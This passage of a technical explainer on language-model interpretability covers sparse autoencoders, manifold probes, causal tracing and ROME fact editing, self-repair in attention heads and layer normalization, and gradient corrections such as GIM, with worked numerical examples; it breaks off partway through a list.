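$$\tfrac12\lVert h-Wf\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$$

where the columns of $W$ are the true directions, and $\lVert f\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of this push. The recovered values had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true ones at every size, and a classifier trained on them was about 97 percent accurate on new combinations. The compressed vectors therefore still contained the information that the linear probe failed to recover. But this method depends on a complete list of the true directions, called a dictionary.

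### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to learn such a dictionary from activations alone. It converts an activation $h$ into a code $c$, then uses the code to rebuild the activation:

$$c=\sigma\big(E(h-b_0)+b_1\big),\qquad \hat h=Dc+b_0$$

The columns of $D$ are the learned directions, $E$ is a learned matrix, and $b_0$ and $b_1$ are learned vectors. In a ReLU SAE, $\sigma$ sets negative entries to zero, and training minimizes the difference between $h$ and $\hat h$ plus a penalty that keeps the code sparse. A TopK SAE instead keeps only a fixed number of the largest entries. Researchers interpret each entry of the code as a feature, usually by reading the texts that activate it.

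This encoder computes all its readings in a single step, so it can't use one to correct another. Suppose the true feature directions are 120 degrees apart and the feature values are 0.4, 1 and 0. The readings are then -0.1, 0.8 and -0.7, which a ReLU encoder without biases turns into 0, 0.8 and 0, so the first feature disappears. Garg and colleagues prove that adding a bias and a nonlinear function to a linear probe doesn't substantially raise the number of features it can handle. Vompa concludes that standard SAEs share the limits of linear probes, and proposes an SAE that repeatedly compares its reconstruction with the activation and corrects the code.

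Barin-Pacela and colleagues found, however, that a better encoder didn't help much. They kept the SAEs' learned dictionaries and replaced the encoders with the search described above. For most types of SAE, the correlation with the true features stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4. An older method, which alternates between searching for codes and improving the dictionary, reached 0.75 to 0.95 when the number of features was small. The SAEs had learned the wrong directions, which no encoder can correct. TopK SAEs were an exception at small sizes. With 100 features, their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones.

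With 5,000 features, every method failed to learn the dictionary. Average cosine similarities were only about 0.2 to 0.35. A TopK SAE marked about ten features as active in each example, and only about 3 percent of the marked features were actually active. The shortage of data may again be partly responsible, since these runs also had only 5,000 training examples. But with 100 features, a ReLU SAE improved only marginally as the training set grew to 100,000 examples.

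These results come from synthetic data, where the true directions are known. In a language model, researchers have no known directions to compare an SAE's with, so they rely on indirect tests, which can be too lenient. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and others in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

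### Features that lie on curves

So far, each feature has had one direction and a value that measures how strongly it is present. That description suits a feature like "mentions a cat" better than a year or a place. Suppose a model placed the twelve months evenly around a circle. The position on the circle would identify the month exactly. But a linear probe trained to predict the month's number from 1 to 12 would have an $R^2$ of only 0.63, because it can't reproduce the jump from 12 back to 1.

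*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) develops a probe for such cases. When a quantity such as the year varies, its contribution to the activation traces a curve, or a sheet if the quantity is a location. These shapes are called representation manifolds. The model adds everything else it represents to the same activation, so the shape isn't directly visible.

An ordinary probe would try to predict $z$ itself. Modell's Manifold Probe also learns which function $g(z)$ is easiest to predict. It minimizes

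$$\sum_i\big(g(z_i)-v\cdot h_i-c\big)^2+\lambda_v\lVert v\rVert^2+\lambda_g\int g''(z)^2\,dz$$

where $h_i$ is the activation for example $i$, $v$ is the probe vector and $c$ is a constant. The last two terms favour small weights and smooth functions. To rule out the trivial solution $g=0$, the function must have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The probe then looks for a second function that is uncorrelated with the first, then a third, and so on. For the months on a circle, it would find a cosine and a sine. Finally, it uses regression to find the direction $u_k$ along which the activations vary with each function $g_k$, and adds up the results to estimate the curve, $u_1g_1(z)+u_2g_2(z)+\dots$

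Modell applied the method to Llama 2-7b, using the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and the names of 17,381 places in the United States, and held out half of each set for testing. For the titles, the function that the probe could predict best was almost the year itself, so an ordinary linear probe had already found the main part of the representation. But the probe also found further functions, and after a rotation that made them easier to interpret, five of them roughly separated the decades, with test $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.44. For places, the best function was more predictable than either latitude or longitude, and many of the rotated functions picked out individual states.

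To test whether the model uses the curve, Modell multiplied the curve's point for a chosen year by 100 and added it to the activation at the last token of a title. When the model then completed a sentence about the release date, years close to the chosen one became more likely. The effect was largest at layers 8 and 14 and absent from layer 20 onward, and success varied considerably with the chosen year. Modell compared the intervention with runs without one, not with steps along a straight line, so the results don't show that the curvature itself matters to the model.

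The method may need tens of thousands of examples for a large model. It also assumes that the quantity is independent of everything else in the activation, which is doubtful for release dates. Older songs differ from newer ones in more than age, so the estimated curve may include some of those other differences.

Curved representations can be compatible with linear representation. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) argues that much of the complex geometry found in models can arise from features that add linearly, because their arrangement reflects patterns in the data. It identifies a possible exception in "value-coding" features, where a position along a direction stands for a coordinate, such as the cosine of an angle. If months are encoded this way, doubling the vector for March doesn't represent March more strongly.

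### How close to linear real features are

Many properties of real language models seem close to linear. Garg and colleagues cite successful probes for sentiment and board-game state, and experiments that changed a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues obtained similar results when they moved from synthetic data to Gemma-2-2B. Linear probes on its activations averaged 95.6 percent accuracy across eight text-classification tasks, compared with 94.6 percent for classifiers that used TopK SAE codes. The older dictionary-learning method, combined with a separate search for each activation, reached 95.8 percent. On Pythia-70M, all three approaches scored about 92 percent.

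If overlap caused serious trouble for these properties on ordinary text, the linear probes should have done worse. But researchers can only probe for properties they can name and label, and those may be easier to read than others. The test texts also resembled the training texts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds particular combinations of concepts in natural language, so their evidence that new combinations break probes comes only from synthetic data. The truth probes that failed on negated statements may be an example in natural language, but they could have failed for other reasons.

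### Claims about single neurons

Distributed representations also make it risky to judge a feature by one neuron. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained probes limited to a few neurons at a time on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, 2023). In an early layer of one model, they found three neurons that responded to the phrase "social security". Each also responded to many unrelated phrases, some more strongly, but the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed. Looking at the inputs that most strongly activate one of these neurons would therefore not reveal that it helps represent "social security".

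Other neurons seemed to have a single role. In each of two models, for example, one neuron was active on French text. Gurnee and colleagues set each of these neurons to zero and measured the change in loss, the prediction error that training minimizes. On French text, the loss rose by an average of 8 percent in the 70-million-parameter model but only 0.2 percent in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The loss on text in other languages barely changed.

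The larger model has about 524,000 neurons and the smaller one about 12,000, so the larger model can spread French processing across many more neurons. Gurnee and colleagues also found that some larger models have separate neurons for narrower versions of a feature that one neuron covers in a smaller model. The experiment didn't establish which explanation applies to French, and it removed only one neuron from each model. The 0.2 percent rise measures the effect of removing that neuron from the larger model, which may be a small fraction of the effect of removing all information about the text's language.

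## How causal tracing locates a fact

Setting a neuron to zero, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the French neurons, shows what a model can't do without it. Causal tracing starts with a model that no longer gives the right answer and tests which activations restore that answer. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it to look for where a language model recalls a fact, such as which city a landmark is in.

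### Three runs

The procedure needs a prompt that the model completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". It then runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the unchanged prompt, and the researcher saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle". The rest of the prompt stays as it was.
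3. In the restored run, the noise is the same, but at one token position and one layer the researcher overwrites the activation with the one saved from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. The tracing effect of an activation is the amount by which restoring it raises that probability:

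$$\text{tracing effect}=p(o\mid s_{\text{noise}},r,v_{t,\ell})-p(o\mid s_{\text{noise}},r)$$

Here $o$ is the right answer, $s_{\text{noise}}$ is the subject with noise, $r$ is the rest of the prompt, and $v_{t,\ell}$ is the clean activation at token $t$ and layer $\ell$. Suppose that restoring the vector at the last piece of "Needle" in layer 10 brings the probability up to 0.462 (an invented number). The tracing effect is then 0.461. To compare facts that the model knows with different degrees of confidence, Hase and colleagues divide the effect by the whole loss:

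$$\text{fractional effect}=\frac{p(o\mid s_{\text{noise}},r,v_{t,\ell})-p(o\mid s_{\text{noise}},r)}{p(o\mid s,r)-p(o\mid s_{\text{noise}},r)}$$

In the example this is $0.461/0.922=0.5$, so restoring the vector recovers half of what the noise removed. Repeating the third run for every position and layer produces a map of effects. The Space Needle prompt has nine tokens, so in a model with 28 layers the map requires 252 restored runs.

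Some parts of the map show large effects by construction. Restoring the last token's vector after the last layer always brings back the full probability, and restoring the embeddings of all the subject's tokens undoes the noise. The informative places lie in between, but a large effect there still has two possible explanations. The vector may already contain "Seattle", or it may only identify the Space Needle, with later layers retrieving the city.

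### What the map showed in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, completes correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Restoring vectors had large effects at the end of the prompt in the last layers, as expected, and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring the vector of that subject token at layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half of the drop caused by the noise.

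The vector at layer 15 is a running total, so restoring it doesn't show which components caused the effect. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of MLPs and attention blocks separately. At the last subject token, restoring ten consecutive MLPs raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, while restoring ten attention blocks raised it by only 1.6. At the end of the prompt, attention had the larger effect.

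Meng and colleagues also tested whether the vector already contains the answer. They restored the vector at the last subject token but froze all the MLP outputs at that token at their values from the corrupted run. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. The effect of the low-layer vectors therefore apparently depends on later MLPs turning the subject into an answer. Part of the contrast could arise because the frozen MLPs still add outputs computed from noise, and more of them add to a vector restored early. But freezing the attention blocks in the same way caused no such transition between low and high layers, which supports a special role for the MLPs.

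Meng and colleagues hypothesized from these results that when the model recalls a fact, middle-layer MLPs receive a vector that identifies the subject and add stored properties of that subject to the residual stream. Attention in higher layers would then copy the relevant information to the last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

The location varies considerably between facts, which the averages don't show. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token for the manufacturer was "Windows", not the last word, and for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", the word "Electric" made no difference. When Meng and colleagues chose the best ten consecutive MLPs separately for each fact, the restored probability averaged 23.6 percent, compared with 15.0 percent at the best location common to all facts. Picking the highest of many measurements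 biases the average upward, so that difference overstates how much the location varies.

### Choices that change the map

The noise has to be strong enough to make the right answer unlikely. Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings and averaged over ten random samples. With noise of only one standard deviation, the right answer's probability barely fell, so restoring an activation could recover little. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, note that models often assign higher probabilities in some languages than in others, and that prompts in those languages can need more noise. They checked that the noise pushed the right answer below a set probability in every language. In their maps for Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model, facts about capital cities appeared in similar layers in each language.

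Meng and colleagues also varied the shape of the noise and, in another test, corrupted the token after the subject as well. The effects shrank somewhat, but the pattern remained. All these versions give the model embeddings that match no word, so a restored activation may be repairing damage that no real text would cause. The alternative is to swap the subject, for example with "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" as the second prompt, so that both runs process ordinary text. The two names must have the same number of tokens, or the positions won't line up.

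Swapping one name for another limits causal tracing to what differs between the two, much as the choice of baseline does in SHAP. The Space Needle and the Eiffel Tower are both landmarks, so a component that only detects "this is a landmark" behaves the same in both runs and doesn't show up on the map, although noise might have revealed it.

The choice of measure affects the result as much as the choice of corruption. In the Space Needle example, the log odds of "Seattle" against all other tokens are 2.5 in the clean run and -6.9 in the corrupted run. Suppose two components each supply half of that difference of 9.4. Restoring one of them raises the log odds to -2.2, a probability of only 0.10. Its fractional effect on the probability is 0.11, although it supplies half of the evidence for the answer. The probability scale also hides components that lower the log odds of "Seattle", because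 restoring them can't noticeably reduce a probability that is already 0.001.

A logit difference avoids both problems, but it requires a rival answer. For the prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", the rival to "Virginia" might be "Milan". Restoring an activation can raise the logit of "Virginia" relative to "Milan" while the model still prefers a third answer. Logit differences and probabilities therefore complement each other, and a component that looks important on only one should be examined further.

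Researchers must also decide how many layers to restore at once. A single MLP adds only a little to the residual stream, and Meng and colleagues restored ten together because they found that restoring just one generally had a negligible effect. On the probability scale, restoring ten layers can have an effect many times larger than the sum of their separate effects, as with the two components above, so a strong result for a window of layers doesn't mean that any one of them has a strong effect alone.

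Windows also distort the results near the first and last layers. Hase and colleagues point out that with a ten-layer window, the value at layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, while the value at layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, so layer 5 has an advantage over layers 1 to 4. When they made the window smaller, the peak for one cluster of facts moved from layer 5 towards layer 1, and the peak for another moved from layer 24 towards layer 28, the last layer.

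### Restoring and corrupting

Patching can also run in the other direction, by inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run. Restoring a clean activation tests whether it is enough to bring the answer back when the rest of the run is corrupted. Inserting a corrupted one tests whether the model needs the clean activation when everything else is intact. The results can be opposite, as two simple arrangements show:

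| How two components support the answer | Restore one in the corrupted run | Corrupt one in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough alone | The answer returns | The answer stays |
| Both are necessary | The answer stays lost | The answer disappears |

If two attention heads both copy "Seattle" to the last token, restoring either one in a corrupted run helps recover the answer, but corrupting just one in a clean run has no effect because the other still supplies it. The results are reversed when the lookup needs both the subject's identity from one component and something else from another. Restoring only one of these components doesn't help, while corrupting either one disrupts the answer. A zero in either kind of map is therefore weak evidence that a component is irrelevant. Later layers can also compensate for the damage when a component is corrupted in a clean run, which is called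 self-repair.

Causal tracing restores activations after corrupting only the subject, so the words "is in the city of" reach the model intact in all three runs. The map can therefore show where information about the Space Needle travels, but it shows little about how the model determines that the answer should be a city.

### Diffusion models and mixtures of experts

In a GPT-style model, each position can draw only on the text up to that point, so the last subject token is the first position that can use the subject's whole name. That alone would make it a natural place to recall facts about the subject. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested masked diffusion models, which don't have this restriction. These models start from a row of mask tokens and fill them in over several steps, and each position can draw on the text on both sides, as in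 BERT.

Park and Jo compared two masked diffusion language models with GPT-style models of similar size, pairing LLaDA with LLaMA-3-8B and Dream with Qwen2.5-7B. To trace a fact, they appended eight mask tokens to the prompt and measured the probability of the answer at the first one. In all four models, early-to-middle MLPs had large effects at the last subject token. Dream's result is weak evidence that the location is the same across both types of model, because its developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5. LLaDA's result is stronger evidence, since its developers trained it from scratch.

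The effects were smaller in the diffusion models. The table gives the highest average fractional effect at the last subject token, in percent, for facts that the models knew with similar confidence:

| Probability of the answer in the clean run | LLaMA | LLaDA | Qwen | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 78 | 14 | 77 | 35 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 59 | 23 | 74 | 45 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 86 | 49 | 93 | 67 |

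Because the gap remains when the models are equally confident, Park and Jo conclude that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. The results fit that conclusion, but the probability scale exaggerates the difference. If several places each supply part of the evidence, restoring one of them recovers a much smaller fraction of the probability than its share of the evidence.

*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) applies causal tracing to mixture-of-experts models. Each layer in these models has many small MLPs, called experts, in place of one large MLP. A router chooses a few experts for each token, and the layer adds up their outputs. Restoring the layer's total output can bring back an answer without showing whether one expert was responsible.

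Lu and colleagues measured the logit difference between the true answer and a false one. They used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert in each model, then tested those choices on another 128. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses eight at a time. Restoring the whole output of layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.90, and restoring one expert's contribution raised it by 0.46. Other active experts in the layer had much less effect on average. Inserting that expert's contribution from an unrelated fact had almost no effect (-0.03), so the restored contribution carried something specific to the fact.

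Mixtral-8x7B has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. Restoring layer 19 raised the logit difference by 0.46, but the chosen expert contributed only 0.10, less than the other active experts did on average. Together, the two active experts reproduced the layer's effect, and their effect was 0.30 larger than that of randomly chosen pairs, so the pair was the smallest unit that explained the recovery.

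These effects are modest. A rise of 0.46 multiplies the odds of the true answer over the false one by about 1.6, and restoring the Qwen3 expert never made the true answer the model's top choice. Lu and colleagues also patched only the last position of the prompt, so their results don't test the claim about the last subject token.

### Editing a fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis by changing the model's weights. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix of an MLP as a memory. The neuron activations that enter the matrix are the key, and the output that it adds to the residual stream is the value. (These keys and values have nothing to do with those in attention.) To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes three steps:

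1. Record the neuron activations at the last subject token, averaged over 50 short random texts placed before the subject. This average is the key $k_*$.
2. Search for an output $v_*$ that makes "Paris" the likely answer. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a" close to what they were.
3. Change the matrix $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$:

$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

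The vectors are columns, and $C$ measures how the entries of the keys vary together in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes in proportion to $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$. The formula minimizes the total change over the sampled keys.

Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. After the edit, the model preferred the new answer to the old one for nearly every original prompt and for 96.4 percent of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it preferred the correct answer 75.4 percent of the time, down from 78.1 percent before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did about as well on the original prompts, but it lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4 percent.

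ROME worked best at the last subject token, and its edits carried over best to paraphrases when made around layer 18, close to the peak of the causal traces. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts. But they compared averages over many facts. If tracing shows where a particular fact is, it should also show where to edit that fact.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

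Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. They used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact at nine different layers, one layer at a time. Their measure of success was the rewrite score:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{false answer})-p_{\text{before}}(\text{false answer})}{1-p_{\text{before}}(\text{false answer})}$$

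If an edit raises the probability of the false answer from 0.02 to 0.99, the score is $0.97/0.98$, or about 0.99. The tracing effect at each layer is the largest fractional effect, over all tokens, of restoring five neighbouring MLPs.

If tracing is a guide to editing, edits at layer 6 should succeed most for facts with large tracing effects there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success at that layer was slightly negative, at -0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then used regressions to predict the rewrite scores. The choice of layer alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.947, the tracing effect alone gave 0.016, and the two together gave 0.948.

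Most of the $R^2$ of 0.947 seems to reflect the failure of edits at the last layer. ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every other layer, so there was little variation to explain among them. The regression errors that Hase and colleagues report imply that the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32, close to the 0.31 that perfect edits at eight layers and complete failures at the ninth would give.

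Results for paraphrased prompts are more informative, because the choice of layer left more of the variance unexplained. Layer choice alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.279, and adding the tracing effect raised it only to 0.303. In case most facts are too spread out for location to matter, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers. Adding the tracing effect there raised $R^2$ for the rewrite score only from 0.927 to 0.929. Tests with GPT-2 XL, another dataset and a method that sets clean activations to zero led to the same conclusion.

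One objection is that inserting a false answer is a different task from restoring a true one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other kinds of edit, some of them much closer to causal tracing. They also used three methods besides ROME. One was MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, and the others were fine-tuning of one layer and of five adjacent layers, with a limit on the size of the change. The table shows $R^2$ for fine-tuning of five layers:

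| Variant | Aim of the edit | Layer alone | Layer and tracing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make a false answer likely | 0.775 | 0.777 |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the corrupted run's answer likely | 0.751 | 0.752 |
| Fact Erasure | Make the true answer unlikely | 0.698 | 0.700 |
| Fact Amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 0.424 | 0.436 |
| Fact Forcing | Make the true answer likely despite noise on the subject | 0.634 | 0.666 |

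Fact Forcing, which has the same input and goal as causal tracing, was the only variant with a clear positive relationship. Even so, the largest gain for any combination of variant and method was only 0.032. Because changing the target answer or the direction of the edit made little difference, Hase and colleagues attribute the relationship to the noise in the input. Editing a model to answer correctly when its input is noisy has little practical use, and even for this task they found that always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

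Their explanation is that information builds up gradually in the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers add. Many layers could store a given fact, and it happens to be stored in some of them. They find it surprising that many layers could store the same fact, because transformers usually work badly when their layers are rearranged. Meng and colleagues had claimed that rearranging layers changes little, in support of their conjecture about interchangeable layers. Both papers cite the same 2021 study of BERT for these opposite claims.

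### Where information flows

Causal tracing could correctly identify where information flows and still be a poor guide to where to edit. Suppose, as an invented example, that layers 5 to 9 together add 4 to the logit difference between "Seattle" and "Paris", and layer 20 adds nothing. An edit that makes layer 20 subtract 10 will change the answer to "Paris". The edit's success is not evidence that layer 20 supplied any of the original 4. Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows where the model carries information, while editing tests where a change has the most useful effect.

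This defence weakens the original argument. If edits succeed almost anywhere, ROME's success in the middle layers is no longer good evidence that the model stores facts there. That success fits the conjecture that any middle MLP could hold a fact, but ROME also worked at layers 1 and 25 of GPT-J, which are outside the middle.

Blocking the suspected route is a better check on the flow of information. Park and Jo set the outputs of ten consecutive MLPs at the last subject token to zero and measured how far the log probability of the answer fell. It fell most at largely the same layers where restoration had helped most, with a rank correlation between the two measures of 0.95 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream. This is useful support, because removal and restoration have different weaknesses. But the correlations probably make the agreement look more precise than it is. Neighbouring windows share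 nine of their ten layers, so both curves are smooth, and any two smooth curves that fall towards the later layers will rank the layers in much the same order.

Park and Jo also compared tracing effects with editing success across layers. The two agreed closely in LLaDA (rank correlation 0.98) but followed different patterns in Dream. The LLaDA result doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because it concerns averages over facts. A layer with a high average tracing effect can also be good for editing on average, even if the tracing effect for a single fact doesn't help choose which layer to edit for that fact.

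Tracing has been a better guide to the choice of token. Hase and colleagues credit it with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Edits to both of Park and Jo's main diffusion models were also most successful at that token, and much less successful at tokens after the subject. Hase and colleagues add that a fact-by-fact comparison, like the one they made for layers, would be stronger evidence for the choice of token.

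## Why changing one component at a time misstates its importance

Causal tracing and most ablation studies change one component, or a few neighbouring layers, and treat the resulting change in the output as a measure of what that component does. But the rest of the model then receives altered activations and can compensate for part of the loss. When this self-repair occurs, the measured effect is smaller than the component's contribution to the original answer.

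Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair by comparing two numbers for an attention head. The head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the right next token, with no later component involved. The other number is the change in that logit when they replace the head's output with its output on an unrelated text. If nothing later in the model responded, the logit would change by exactly as much as the direct effect. They therefore define

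$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit directly and its replacement adds nothing. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. A negative result for this head would mean that later components relied on its output and did worse without it.

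Rushing and Nanda ran this test on ordinary text, up to a million tokens per model, and averaged each head's result over the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many later-layer heads showed self-repair in models of several sizes and families. The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied too much between tokens for a fixed correction factor to work. On some tokens, the right answer's logit even rose when they replaced a head that had favoured it.

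### Backup attention heads

The best-known case of self-repair is in GPT-2 small, on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". In 2023, Wang and colleagues described a circuit for this task, a set of components that together produce the behaviour. Three of its heads, the name movers, copy "Mary" to the output.

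Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three name mover heads reduced the logit difference between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined direct contribution of eight other heads, which Wang and colleagues had identified as backups, rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response was helping to sustain the answer.

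Some of the repair comes from heads that normally work against the right answer. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports that head L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) usually lowers the logit difference by 1.25, but raises it by 0.27 once the name movers are removed. Earlier research partly explains such reversals by copy suppression, in which a head lowers a word's logit when other components have already raised it, so the head has less to suppress without the name movers.

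The heads labelled "backup" also behave quite differently from one another. Wang and colleagues chose the eight by their direct effect after removing the name movers, not by how much that effect had grown. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared each head's total effect with and without the name movers. The total effect changed by at most 0.02 for three of the four backups that most resemble name movers. The effect of L10H2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. These results don't contradict the rise that Gong and colleagues found, which was in the direct contribution of all eight heads together. But they show that membership of the backup group is weak evidence of whether a head compensates when the name movers fail.

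### Layer normalization

Self-repair doesn't require another head. Before the unembedding, the model divides its final vector by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, because the head's output tends to point in a similar direction to the rest. The new factor $S'$ is then smaller than $S$, and everything that remains becomes larger. If no other component responds, Rushing and Nanda show that the logit changes by

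$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The 2 percent rescaling therefore offsets more than half of the head's direct effect.

To isolate this mechanism, they looked at the last layer of Pythia-160M, where the attention block and the MLP run in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after a head. They tested one such head, again on the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. $S/S'$ was above 1 on 91 percent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from another text, 99 percent when they used its average output, and 100 percent when they set its output to zero. For another head in that layer, setting the output to zero could raise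 the right answer's logit even where the head's direct effect had raised it, so a researcher who relied on zero ablation might conclude that the head was harmful.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization accounts for possibly 30 percent of the self-repair of direct effects. That share should depend on the measure, since rescaling multiplies the existing value. In the example, it adds 0.30 to a logit of 15 but would add only 0.06 to a logit difference of 3. Rescaling can strengthen a preference between two answers but can't reverse it, apart from the effect of constant terms.

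MLPs also contribute to self-repair. Some neurons normally cancel part of what earlier components have written, and they cancel less when a head's output is missing. Rushing and Nanda found that a small set of neurons accounts for most of this effect, but the set differs from prompt to prompt.

### Softmax redistribution

Self-repair can also happen inside a single attention head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a head that attends to three positions with weights [0.5, 0.5, 0], where the values are [1, 1, 0]. Its output is $0.5\times1+0.5\times1+0\times0=1$.

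To remove an attention score, we set it to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. If we remove only the first score, the softmax gives all the weight to the second position, and the output is still 1. Removing only the second score also leaves the output at 1. If we remove both, all the weight goes to the third position and the output drops to 0. Each score seems irrelevant on its own, although the two together determine the output. The repeated word "perfect" was redundant in a similar way, because averaging identical values meant that extra copies had no effect.

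This compensation doesn't occur when we remove a value. Setting the first value to zero and leaving the weights unchanged lowers the output to 0.5. The problem therefore affects components that matter because they direct attention through queries and keys, not those that supply the information to be copied.

Gradients miss these components too. Let $z$ be the logit we want to explain, $a_j$ the attention score for position $j$, $s_j$ the corresponding weight, and $g_j=\partial z/\partial s_j$ the sensitivity of the logit to that weight. Raising one score raises its own weight and lowers all the others:

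$$\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial a_j}=s_j(1-s_j),\qquad \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial a_j}=-s_js_k\quad(k\neq j)$$

The chain rule adds up the consequences for the logit:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}=s_j(1-s_j)\,g_j-\sum_{k\neq j}s_js_k\,g_k=s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k)$$

The last step uses the fact that the weights sum to one, so $1-s_j$ is the sum of the other weights. Each term in the final sum contains the difference between two sensitivities. If two positions hold the same value, $g_j=g_k$ and their term is zero. If position $k$ has a tiny weight, its term is tiny whatever it holds. The gradient therefore nearly vanishes when all the positions with substantial weight supply the same information. Edin and colleagues turn this into a bound. If the sensitivities agree at every position whose weight exceeds $\varepsilon$, then for each of those positions

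$$\left|\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}\right|\le\varepsilon\,s_j\sum_{k:\,s_k\le\varepsilon}|g_j-g_k|$$

A real softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so a more realistic example has attention weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 on values of 1, 1 and 0, which gives a head output of $z=0.98$. The derivative of $z$ with respect to the first weight is 1, but its derivative with respect to the first score is $0.49\times0.02\times(1-0)=0.0098$. Removing the first score and renormalizing lowers the output from 0.98 to 0.96, while removing the first two scores lowers it to 0.

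Edin and colleagues searched for such cases in language models by examining the most influential 1 percent of attention weights. They counted a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal sensitivities. Every input contained some, with averages of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts are rough because the researchers chose the thresholds to get examples to plot. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a bigger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

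### GIM: changing the backward pass

Edin and colleagues' remedy is Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM). It leaves the model's predictions alone and changes backpropagation, the backward pass that computes gradients, in three places:

1. At each softmax, GIM divides the attention scores by a temperature of 2 and recomputes the weights, which makes them more even. The weights 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 become 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and the product $s_1s_3$ that kept the gradient small rises from 0.0098 to 0.042.
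2. At each normalization, GIM treats the divisor as a constant, so that the gradient ignores the enlargement of what remains.
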